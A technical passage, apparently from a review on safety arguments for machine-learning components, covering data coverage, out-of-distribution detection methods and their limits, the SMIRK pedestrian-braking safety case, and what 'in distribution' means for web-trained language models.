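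But Cheng and colleagues doubt that it is of much direct use for a safety argument. In conventional code, a programmer chooses what a condition such as "if the speed is above 50" means, so a test that exercises it also exercises a situation that matters. Nobody assigns a meaning to a neuron, so researchers can only try to work out afterwards what it responds to.

Strict coverage rules from conventional software also work poorly for neural networks. Safety-critical code often has to satisfy MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. A network whose neurons use a smooth function such as tanh has no decisions to test, so it satisfies the rule trivially. With the common ReLU function, each neuron makes a kind of decision, because it either passes its value on or outputs zero. A thousand such neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns,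 far too many to test.

Plain neuron coverage has the opposite weakness, because it can be too easy to achieve. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and each is active for a random 10% of images. After 100 images, the expected number of neurons never activated is 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.03. The images would almost certainly achieve full neuron coverage, even if they were all taken by day. Real neurons are not independent, and some respond very rarely, so coverage usually rises more slowly than this.

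Burton writes that measures of a network's internal behaviour may increase confidence in other evidence, but do not necessarily measure properties that lead to errors. He asks for a clear correlation between what developers measure and the failures that matter for safety. These objections rest on reasoning about how networks work, not on experiments. An experiment would have to compare test sets of the same size with high and low neuron coverage, and check which reveals more of the errors that later occur in operation.

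### Using coverage to find and fix gaps

Coverage of the inputs is easier to defend because developers can collect or simulate data for a missing combination. The VerticalCAS analysis lists the missing combinations, so engineers can simulate encounters that contain them, add the results to the data, and measure coverage again. If a road-sign classifier's data lack images from rainy mornings, developers can send a car out on one, or synthesise the images if they can argue that these are realistic enough.

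Developers who can't fill a gap in the data can instead exclude the missing condition from the intended operating conditions. If a self-driving car's data include no images of heavy snow, the safety case can exclude heavy snow, provided that the car can recognise it and hand over control. AMLAS accepts that most practical data sets are incomplete, and requires developers to explain why the remaining gaps do not undermine confidence in the component. A reviewer can object to particular gaps when developers list them, which is harder when developers state only that the data are representative.

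Coverage also lets developers reweight a test result when the operational profile changes, because reweighting requires test images of every condition that occurs in use. Results for rare conditions with few images will still be imprecise.

Adding data to fill gaps conflicts with keeping realistic proportions. In the August 2026 method by Stefani and colleagues, developers check the proportions first and the combinations second, and repeat the first check whenever they add data. If a combination occurs once in a million encounters, a set of 100,000 images with realistic proportions will probably not contain it, and adding 50 examples makes it 500 times as common as it is in operation. Developers can avoid this conflict by adding such examples only to the separate verification set of hard cases and estimating the failure rate from a random sample of operational data.

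## Detecting unfamiliar inputs at run time

However carefully developers collect data, a car will sometimes meet a sign unlike any in their images, such as one covered in snow when the images include no snow. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is at run time and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so that the car doesn't have to rely on the component's answer. Because it scores each image separately, it can raise the alarm before the car reaches the junction, whereas a batch monitor needs many images to detect a change.

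### From score to fallback

A detector works in four steps:

1. Developers choose a score, a formula that turns an image into a number. In this section, a high number means a familiar image.
2. They calculate the score for many images that they regard as familiar, and set a threshold. If 5% of familiar images score below it, 5% will cause false alarms.
3. In operation, the detector scores each new image while the component works out its answer.
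4. If the score is below the threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the system switches to a fallback.

The fallbacks Hodge and colleagues mention are calling a human operator and switching to a safe mode with reduced performance. Developers can also use the flagged images to retrain the component.

Each alarm results from a statistical test, on a single image, of the null hypothesis that the image comes from the reference distribution. A single image can be evidence against this hypothesis only if such images are rare or absent in the reference data. A detector therefore does not replace the batch monitor, which detects changes in the proportions of familiar images.

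Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which score an input's unfamiliarity using the component's own calculations, from wrappers, which use a separate algorithm. A filter needs little extra computing, but its quality depends on that of the component. A wrapper's score is more independent but takes more time to compute.

### Three kinds of score

The last layer of a classifier network produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

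p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

s(x) = max_c p(c | x)

Suppose a component distinguishes three kinds of sign. For a clear stop sign, its logits are 6, 2 and 1, which gives a score of 0.98. For a badly blurred sign, they are 2, 1.5 and 1, which gives a score of 0.51. If scores below 0.8 trigger an alarm, only the blurred sign triggers one.

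The Mahalanobis distance uses the layer before the logits, whose outputs are called features. Write e(x) for the features of image x, μ_c for the average features of the training images in class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of the usual variation. Suppose a network has only two features, colour and shape, which vary independently. In training images of stop signs, the colour feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the shape feature 0.1. An image two units from the average in colour scores −2²/1² = −4, while an image one unit from the average in shape scores −1²/0.1² = −100. The second image is far more unusual, although it is closer to the average in ordinary distance.

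A generative model can provide a score without a classifier. It learns to estimate p(x), the probability density of an image under the reference distribution, and the score is log p(x). A related model, the autoencoder, compresses each image to a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Its score is minus the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, because it is expected to rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

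### Error rates when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Researchers usually report two measures of a detector's quality. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same measure as the area under the curve for the sepsis models. For a detector it is the probability that a random familiar image x scores higher than a random unfamiliar image x′, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(x) > s(x′)) + ½ · P(s(x) = s(x′))

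An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation of familiar and unfamiliar images, and guessing gives 0.5. The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR@95) is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass. A "false positive" here is an unfamiliar image that raises no alarm. Hodge and colleagues use the term for the opposite error, a familiar image that raises an alarm, so readers have to check which class a paper counts as positive.

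Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In the stop-sign calculation by Kläs and colleagues, 0.05% of stop signs lie outside the scope, or 50 in 100,000. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others:

| | Unfamiliar signs | Familiar signs | All signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 47.5 | 4,997.5 | 5,045 |
| No alarm | 2.5 | 94,952.5 | 94,955 |
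| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

Unfamiliar signs cause only 47.5 of the 5,045 alarms, or 0.94%. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar signs follow two bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99. Developers can reduce the false alarms by lowering the threshold, but if they lower it until unfamiliar signs cause half of the alarms, the detector catches only about 20 of the 50 unfamiliar signs.

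A car that meets 20 stop signs a day would raise about one false alarm a day and meet an unfamiliar sign about once in 100 days. A false alarm does no harm if the car merely slows down at a sign where it should stop anyway. But the camera also takes pictures where there is no sign, and braking without reason in traffic is dangerous. If the fallback is a request to the driver, the driver may learn that nearly all requests are pointless and stop responding. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it.

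### What the scores measure

Most detectors that researchers have measured do worse than catching 95% of unfamiliar inputs with 5% false alarms. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is because the detectors' scores don't measure whether an input comes from the training distribution. The softmax score measures how sure a classifier is about which known class to choose, and the Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

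In their simplest example, Li and colleagues trained a network on three classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs and tried to detect them by Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. The network had learned only features that help to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. Fur and legs would be enough for that, and dogs have them too.

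A network trained on three classes is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (classes missing from ImageNet-1k), Textures (surface patterns) and iNaturalist (living species). For each network and collection, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the network's features, then tested it on new images of both kinds. The oracle has an advantage over a real detector, which never has examples of the unfamiliar images it will receive, but it still could not cleanly separate the harder collections from the familiar images.

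Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for every method that uses the same features. This is too strong because the oracle is linear, and a nonlinear rule can separate groups of images that no linear classifier can fully separate. The experiment does show that unfamiliar images often don't stand out in any simple way, even to someone who knows what to look for.

They also reduced each network's features to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of variation and kept the number that gave the best Mahalanobis result for each collection. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist images, so developers who don't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't choose the right features in advance.

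Scores based on uncertainty fail in two ways. Classifiers have low confidence on some familiar images because they are ambiguous, such as ImageNet photographs that show several objects. The AUROC for telling these images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Classifiers also have high confidence on some unfamiliar images. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with very high confidence. Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks on the three collections, using the maximum softmax probability with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, 66.5% of unfamiliar images passed without an alarm (FPR@95).

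They found the same in language. BART, a language model from 2019, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and reached 96% accuracy on familiar material. At the 95% threshold, at least 95% of questions from SNLI, a data set built from image captions, passed as familiar. For QNLI, which is built from questions about Wikipedia, the paper's table gives 83% to 88%, but its text gives over 92%. However, SNLI questions are of the same kind as those in the training data, so the model may answer many of them correctly, and flagging those would be unnecessary.

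### Attempts to improve the scores

Larger networks and more training data improve detection, but slowly. With the softmax score, 77% of ImageNet-OOD images went undetected for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and 56% for the largest network Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on an internet-scale collection of images. That network's oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle.

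Pretraining on a larger image collection may improve detection partly because the network has already been trained on images like those it is supposed to flag. In a comparison of 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from ImageNet-21K.

Another remedy is outlier exposure, in which developers also train the classifier on a set of unrelated images and teach it to be unsure about them. The training objective adds a penalty to the usual loss:

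L = (average loss on familiar images) + α · (average loss on outliers, with all classes equally likely as the target)

Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved for most collections with new classes, but not for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look unlike photographs. The network also became less accurate on CIFAR-10 itself, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered or differently collected pictures of the same ten classes. This is a serious problem for a safety argument, because a road component has to read signs in noisy pictures as well as flag unfamiliar ones.

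Developers can also add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network put bottles and cans in the new class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same task, can also reveal a lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that this disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist. In their small experiment with a related Bayesian method, detection got worse as they added training data.

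Generative models seem better suited to the task, because they estimate the reference distribution directly. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p_out(x) / p_in(x)

where p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar images. A generative model trained on familiar images gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones a curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers treats −2 as just as suspicious as 2, although unfamiliar numbers hardly ever fall near −2. With a standard deviation of 1, its AUROC works out at 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, simply ranks larger numbers as less likely and reaches 0.92, the best possible. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred on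 −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08. The best score therefore depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which is what developers don't know.

Real models show a similar pattern. Among generative models trained on celebrity photographs, those that fit the faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures.

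Combining several of these signals does not remove the difficulty. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that for nearly any single-number score, some altered distributions of images produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the original. A detector using such a score flags these altered images no more often than familiar ones. For example, if the score is average brightness, replacing every stop sign with an equally bright speed-limit sign causes no extra alarms. The theorem establishes only that such shifts exist, and a particular one may never occur on the road.

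In practice, the loss of detail matters more for choosing the fallback. With detectors trained on CIFAR-10, Jaziri and colleagues found that scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images well but overlapped for different kinds of unfamiliar image. This matters because a blurred image may call for cleaning the lens, and a new sign for retraining the component. Their own method records several measurements at different noise levels of a diffusion model, and it both detects a shift and identifies its kind. The reasoning behind the theorem also applies to a list of measurements, as long as different images can produce the same list.

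In a safety argument, whether the component is about to make a mistake can matter more than whether the image belongs to the distribution. Li and colleagues count an alarm on an ambiguous but familiar image as false, but the component may well misread that image, so the car is right to slow down. Developers can therefore cite the maximum softmax probability as a warning of likely misses inside the scope, where they can measure how well it works on ordinary test images. It is least useful for unfamiliar images that the component confidently misclassifies, such as the dogs classified as trucks.

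### When detection is learnable

The experiments leave open whether a cleverer method could succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, treat this as a mathematical question. An algorithm receives a finite sample of familiar inputs and has to produce a detector that also sorts familiar inputs into their classes. In operation, the detector meets a mixture

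P = (1 − π) · P_in + π · P_out

where π is the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. Developers don't know P_in and P_out, so the theory considers a set of pairs (P_in, P_out) that might occur. Detection is learnable for that set if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair as the sample grows, at a speed that doesn't depend on the pair.

Ordinary classification has guarantees of this kind that hold for any distribution, because the training examples come from the same distribution the classifier will work on. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection has no such general guarantee. It fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, and it can fail even without overlap. For detectors built on fully connected neural networks, the guarantee is possible in the non-overlapping case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images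 meet this condition, but there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, so the guarantee has little practical value for them.

Suppose 10,000 photographs of German stop signs include none with snow. Snow-covered signs could be a rare part of the distribution the photographs came from, or they could lie outside it. The photographs would look the same in both cases, so a detector based on them has to treat snow the same way in both and will be wrong in one.

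Fang and colleagues also find conditions that favour detection, such as when only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible and a further compatibility condition holds. They conclude that detection can work for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, but that we should not expect a single detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more favourable result by relaxing the definition. Under the strict definition, which they call uniform learnability, a fixed number of examples has to suffice for every possible pair of distributions. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still has to stop at some point and deliver a good detector, but the number of examples may depend on the pair. Several impossible cases then become possible:

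| What developers assume | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a fixed distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the density of either kind changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They never overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
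| As in the previous row, and familiar inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

The procedure accepts an input only if the sample rules out that it is unfamiliar. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than τ away from familiar ones, the procedure accepts everything within τ of a training example and flags the rest. As the sample grows, the accepted region covers more of the familiar inputs, and false alarms become rare.

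Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have such favourable properties. For a safety case, though, the developers would have to justify the distance τ, and a newly designed stop sign may look much like the old one. Covering the familiar inputs could also take too many examples. If those inputs have only ten features and fill a cube with sides 10τ long, a sample would need nearly four billion examples to come within τ of every point. Real data usually fill much less of the space, but that is another assumption to check.

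### Counting a detector as evidence

Kläs and colleagues leave statistical detectors out of their risk calculation because there is no representative sample of unfamiliar images. Developers can measure a detector's false alarms on familiar images, but a high detection rate on a collection of French signs doesn't show how well it would detect fog or a redesigned German sign. Kläs and colleagues still recommend such detectors as a "last line of defense".

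A GPS check counts as evidence that a car is within its intended scope when a border defines that scope, because the GPS position shows directly which side of the border the car is on. Developers can estimate from past data how often the position is wrong. A light sensor gives similar evidence if the scope specifies a minimum light level. Such checks catch only the departures from scope that someone has foreseen, but a statistical detector may catch some unforeseen ones.

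Suppose instead that one stop sign in 500 lies outside the scope. These signs alone use up the whole target of 0.002, so no test can support the claim. If developers credit a detector with catching 80% of them, out-of-scope use takes up only 0.0004, and a test of about 5,700 images without a miss is enough. Support for the claim then depends on the 80% figure, which nobody can justify.

Hodge and colleagues, by contrast, want the specification to give the detector measurable targets, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. They consider "a robust OOD detector" too vague for developers to act on. The two positions are compatible if the target specifies which unfamiliar inputs it covers. For example, developers can show that a detector catches 90% of images with simulated heavy fog and claim that result in the safety case. The positions conflict if they use this 90% as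 the detection rate for all unfamiliar inputs.

### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows where a detector of unfamiliar inputs fits in a safety argument. It describes SMIRK, a demonstration system that recognises pedestrians and brakes automatically in a driving simulator. Both the software and its safety case are open source. SMIRK's pedestrian detector is based on YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a network that finds and classifies objects in a single pass over an image. Borg and colleagues followed the AMLAS process, and believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of it independent of its inventors. The process resulted in 34 pieces of evidence, even though they kept the operational design domain minimal.

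The safety argument starts from careful specification and a transparent implementation, and adds an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector for errors at run time. Hodge and colleagues describe the detector as an autoencoder that scores images by mean squared reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. They note that such scores are less accurate for images near the edge of the familiar distribution, and that adding a Mahalanobis distance can improve accuracy.

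A network can also rebuild some unfamiliar images so well that a detector based on reconstruction error could miss them. Li and colleagues' diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, often accurately restored noisy images from the Textures dataset, which it had never trained on. This is a reason to test reconstruction scores on many kinds of unfamiliar image, though it doesn't show that SMIRK's detector fails, because SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a different kind of network.

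The evidence for SMIRK is also limited because its data come from a simulator. Borg and colleagues report that synthetic training data particularly weaken the negative examples (images of things other than pedestrians). A simulator contains only the objects that someone has modelled, while a real street contains many others that a pedestrian detector could mistake for a person. A detector of unfamiliar inputs whose reference data come from a simulator may also flag ordinary camera images. Moving SMIRK to a real car would therefore require new reference images, a new threshold and new tests of the pedestrian detector.

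### Uses beyond the alarm

Hodge and colleagues recommend detection methods throughout development, not only for alarms on the road:

| Stage | Recommended use |
|---|---|
| Specification | Set measurable targets for the detector and decide how the system responds to an alarm |
| Data management | Look for gaps in the data, wrong labels and images that don't belong |
| Training and verification | Find conditions that the component has not learned, and include detector results in the criteria for release |
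| Operation | Flag single unfamiliar inputs, gradual shifts and new scenarios, and trigger retraining and changes to the safety case |

Using a detector before deployment avoids some of the difficulties of using it as an alarm. Developers who find a cluster of strange images in their own data can look at them, decide whether they fall within the system's scope, and collect more. False alarms take up their time but do not make a car brake. Data quality also affects the detector. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 detection methods in which overall performance clearly dropped when the training labels contained errors. The effects were not systematic and hard to predict.

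They also warn that a component can fail on a familiar image because it has learned the training data badly, and can handle an unfamiliar one correctly. In their example, a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, but neural networks often make very uncertain predictions there. A detector that ignores features irrelevant to the task would avoid this false alarm, but somebody has to establish which features those are.

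A run-time detector must also finish its calculation in time. Few of the papers that Hodge and colleagues reviewed report running times, and even fewer give a worst-case time, which a safety argument needs if the car has to react within a fraction of a second. Hodge and colleagues think that common approximations of Bayesian uncertainty, such as ensembles, are insufficient for most safety-critical use at run time but adequate for verification and for systems with low safety requirements.

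Detectors built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, may transfer more easily between components. But Hodge and colleagues warn that such a model may have seen the supposedly unfamiliar inputs during training, which compromises its ability to detect them.

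## What "in distribution" could mean for a model trained on the web

For the stop-sign component, developers can list the reference data and compare each new image with them. Language models have too much training data for this to be manageable. Developers typically train them on 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Outsiders usually can't inspect the text.

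The textbook definition of "in distribution", which Tamang and colleagues use, compares two whole distributions, so it doesn't apply to a single prompt. Calling one prompt "in distribution" requires a further rule.

Suppose a user asks a language model "can i take ibuprofen with lisinoprl, im 71", misspelling the name of a blood-pressure drug. Seven rules are possible:

| Candidate meaning | What one would have to find out about this prompt |
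|---|---|
| Same sampling process | Whether it arose in the same way as the training text |
| Support | Whether the source of the training text could have produced it at all |
| Exact occurrence | Whether the training text contains this string |
| Likelihood or typicality | Whether its probability under the model is normal for ordinary text |
| Distance | How close the nearest training example is |
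| Familiar task | Whether the training text contained questions about combining drugs |
| Resemblance to later training | Whether it is like the examples from which the model learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests |

A candidate definition of "in distribution" is useful in a safety argument if developers can check whether a prompt meets it, and if meeting it is a reason to expect that test results hold for that prompt.

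### Sampling process and support

Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) points out that the archive's index lists every page in a snapshot, so researchers can draw pages with known probabilities. Picking a random page from a snapshot therefore gives a well-defined distribution. But users do not draw their prompts from the index, so by this definition no prompt is in distribution, even those that models answer well.

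The crawl is also a skewed sample of language. It omits pages that require a login, and *What's in the Box?* (2021) notes that it over-represents young English speakers from developed countries. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) compared C4, a filtered version of the crawl, with 1,000 conversations with ChatGPT. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, but fewer than 1% of the requests concerned news. In more than 30% of the conversations, users asked for stories, role-play or poems, which are scarce in the crawl. These users reached ChatGPT through a website for software developers, so other users may ask for different things.

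The right answers also differ between training and use. In web training, x is the text so far and y is the next token. On a forum, the next post after a question about ibuprofen may be a joke, a wrong answer or another question, but in use the right continuation is sound medical advice. P(y | x) therefore differs even when the question is identical, which is one reason developers train models further on examples of good answers.

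One definition counts a string as in distribution if it is in the support of the model's distribution, meaning that the model gives it a non-zero probability. This definition excludes nothing, not even random characters, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero and a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

One could instead ask whether the web contains prompts of the same broad kind. *Contextures* (2025) holds that for foundation models it is enough to study subpopulation shift, in which groups already present in the training data change their share, because people rarely use a model on completely new data without training it further. Even if this is right, it implies little about a small group. If the average error on the training distribution is ε and a group makes up a share α of it, then

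error on the group ≤ ε / α

because the group's errors alone can't exceed the total. With an average error of 0.1% and a group share of 1%, the error on the group is at most 10%. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the data or less, the bound is 100% or more, so it excludes nothing. Questions about one pair of drugs are surely a much smaller share of the web than that.

### Exact occurrence

Apart from pasted text and stock phrases, almost every prompt longer than 50 tokens does not appear in the training set. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ strings of 50 tokens, and a training set of 20 trillion tokens contains at most 2 × 10¹³ of them. Most of the 10²⁵⁰ strings are gibberish, but even if a writer had only two sensible choices for each token, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, sensible strings, over 50 times as many as the training set could hold.

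Anyone with the training data can check whether a prompt appears in it verbatim, but the result is weak evidence of whether the model will answer correctly. Models answer many new prompts correctly, and a prompt that does appear in the training data may appear there with a wrong answer.

Researchers without access to the training text sometimes use publication dates to choose test data the model has not seen. *LUNA* (2023) describes how test sets made of text published after a model's training cut-off soon go out of date, because newer models have later cut-offs. A later date shows that a text is new, but the text may still closely resemble the training data, as next month's weather report will resemble last month's.

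For images, *OODBench* (2026) uses a looser test, the semantic overlap between a set of unusual images and the training data of open models. It concludes, at 95% confidence, that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of open models. Extending this figure to closed models requires assuming that their training data resemble those of open models.

### Likelihood and typicality

A language model can be used to score its own prompts. For a text of n tokens, the average surprise is

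s(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A low surprise s means that the model gave the tokens high probability. The simplest rule counts a prompt as familiar if s is low, but this goes wrong for text that is too predictable. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Similarly, one word repeated a hundred times can have low surprise, although people seldom write that.

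The typicality rule instead requires s(x) to be close to H, the average surprise of text from the reference distribution. A prompt can then be unfamiliar because it is too surprising or not surprising enough. Developers still have to choose the reference text and decide how close s(x) must be to H.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, note that nobody can directly query the probability of a prompt under "safe and intended use". Their method, T3, therefore replaces it with a comparison:

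1. Three pretrained encoders turn each prompt into three lists of numbers, called embeddings, which represent its meaning.
2. For each embedding, T3 calculates four measures of how the prompt lies among its neighbours in a reference set.
3. A statistical model of these measures, fitted only to harmless prompts, gives the anomaly score.

The reference set has about 40,000 harmless prompts from three open collections of instructions, so "typical" means typical of these collections. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive texts, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of the offensive ones, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. But the offensive texts are tweets and the harmless ones are instructions to a chatbot, so a detector that only recognised tweets would also do well. T3 also reduced wrongful refusals by 75% on a separate benchmark, which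 suggests that it detects more than format.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measure surprise inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. Their score adds the error of this reconstruction to

Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and pᵢ is how often the feature was active in the reference data. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing, while one that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength.

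It is hard to define truly unfamiliar data for a web-scale model, so the researchers first trained a small model on 650 million tokens of children's stories without typing errors. Any typing error was therefore new to the model. When every word had one, nearly 30% more features became active in one layer. The score means something different for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The autoencoder for Llama was trained on recordings of chatbot conversations, so a high score means that a prompt is unlike those conversations, though it may still be ordinary for the web.

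### Distance and the extrapolation argument

"Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with loratadine?" differ by one word, but they have different answers because lisinopril treats high blood pressure and loratadine treats allergies. "Is Advil OK for someone on blood-pressure pills?" shares almost no words with the lisinopril question but needs much the same answer. Whether two prompts are close depends on how they are represented and on the formula used to measure distance. Using the same embeddings, Ganguly and colleagues separated toxic from harmless texts with an AUROC of 0.73 by ordinary distance and 0.94 by Mahalanobis distance.

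A well-known argument concludes that almost every new input lies outside the training data in any case. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, say that a model interpolates when the new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Otherwise it extrapolates. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds

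2^(d/2) / d

The number of points needed is about 1,100 for 30 dimensions but 11 trillion for 100. As a rough guide, 20 trillion points would be enough for about 100 dimensions, whereas Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

They also checked photographs. A network trained on ImageNet turned each image into 512 features, and they picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. The table gives the share of test images that lay inside the hull of the training images:

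| Data set | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the models now in use always extrapolate, and that whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data does not indicate how well a model will perform on it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) supports their view with results from image classifiers that have 64 features.

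Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that earlier work measured extrapolation in the wrong space. If the training points lie on a circle, any new point on the circle falls outside the polygon that joins them, so it counts as extrapolation. But each point can be described by its angle alone, and the new point's angle lies between those of two training points. Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder to compress the last hidden layer of small image classifiers from 128 numbers to a few. Four or eight were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy, and in that smaller space nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

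Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They took the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions, where no corner lies in the convex hull of the others, and drew them in two dimensions using eight standard methods. Many corners then appeared to lie inside the hull of the others. Compression can therefore make points look interpolated when they are not. Bonnasse-Gahot's best defence is that compression preserved accuracy, so it lost little that mattered for the task.

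His other finding is more useful for a safety argument. When he compressed each image to 16 numbers, about half of the test images lay inside the hull, so he could compare them with those outside. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict a correct answer, but being close to a training image usually did. He tested only small classifiers of digits and small photographs, and one family of networks on CIFAR-10 did not fit this pattern for some distance measures. The next section describes similarity experiments on language models.

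Engineers who use the hull as a boundary have met the same problem. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) says the hull may be too conservative a limit on where to trust a fitted model, and discusses an enlarged version. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), which covers simulations of atoms, reports that the hull test classifies most points as out of distribution in high dimensions.

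The argument matters less for the resemblance assumption than its title suggests. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that generalisation in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when all data come from the same distribution, because most of the volume lies near the boundary. In 1,000 dimensions, more than 99.99% of a ball's volume lies in the outer 1% of its radius. The new points in the theorem come from the same distribution as the training points, so the resemblance assumption holds for them, and an error rate measured on some of them applies to the rest. A point outside the hull is therefore not evidence of a distribution shift, and success on such points does not show that a model can cope with one.

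Theory offers some hope for real extrapolation, under strict conditions. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for certain functions of infinitely many variables, with an error that shrinks as a power of the size of the approximation, as it does inside the distribution. One of its main results requires knowing in advance how strongly the function depends on each variable, which nobody knows for answers to medical questions.

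### Familiar tasks and later training

People often use "in distribution" to mean that a task appeared in the model's training data. Web text doesn't come with a list of tasks, though, and the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) says that for modern language models the distinction between tasks inside and outside the distribution becomes blurred. Even on a familiar task such as multiplication, which is common on the web, a model that multiplies two-digit numbers correctly may fail on twenty-digit ones.

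The task rule becomes checkable when an application's developers choose the task. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that in practice one can define out-of-distribution inputs as those irrelevant to the main task. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also starts from the blurred boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and uses a model's internal activity to detect inputs outside a stated domain. Under this approach, a request for a poem is out of distribution for a pharmacy's assistant, even though the web contains many poems. The stated task is an operational design domain, like "public streets in Germany", and it also doesn't specify how common each kind of input is.

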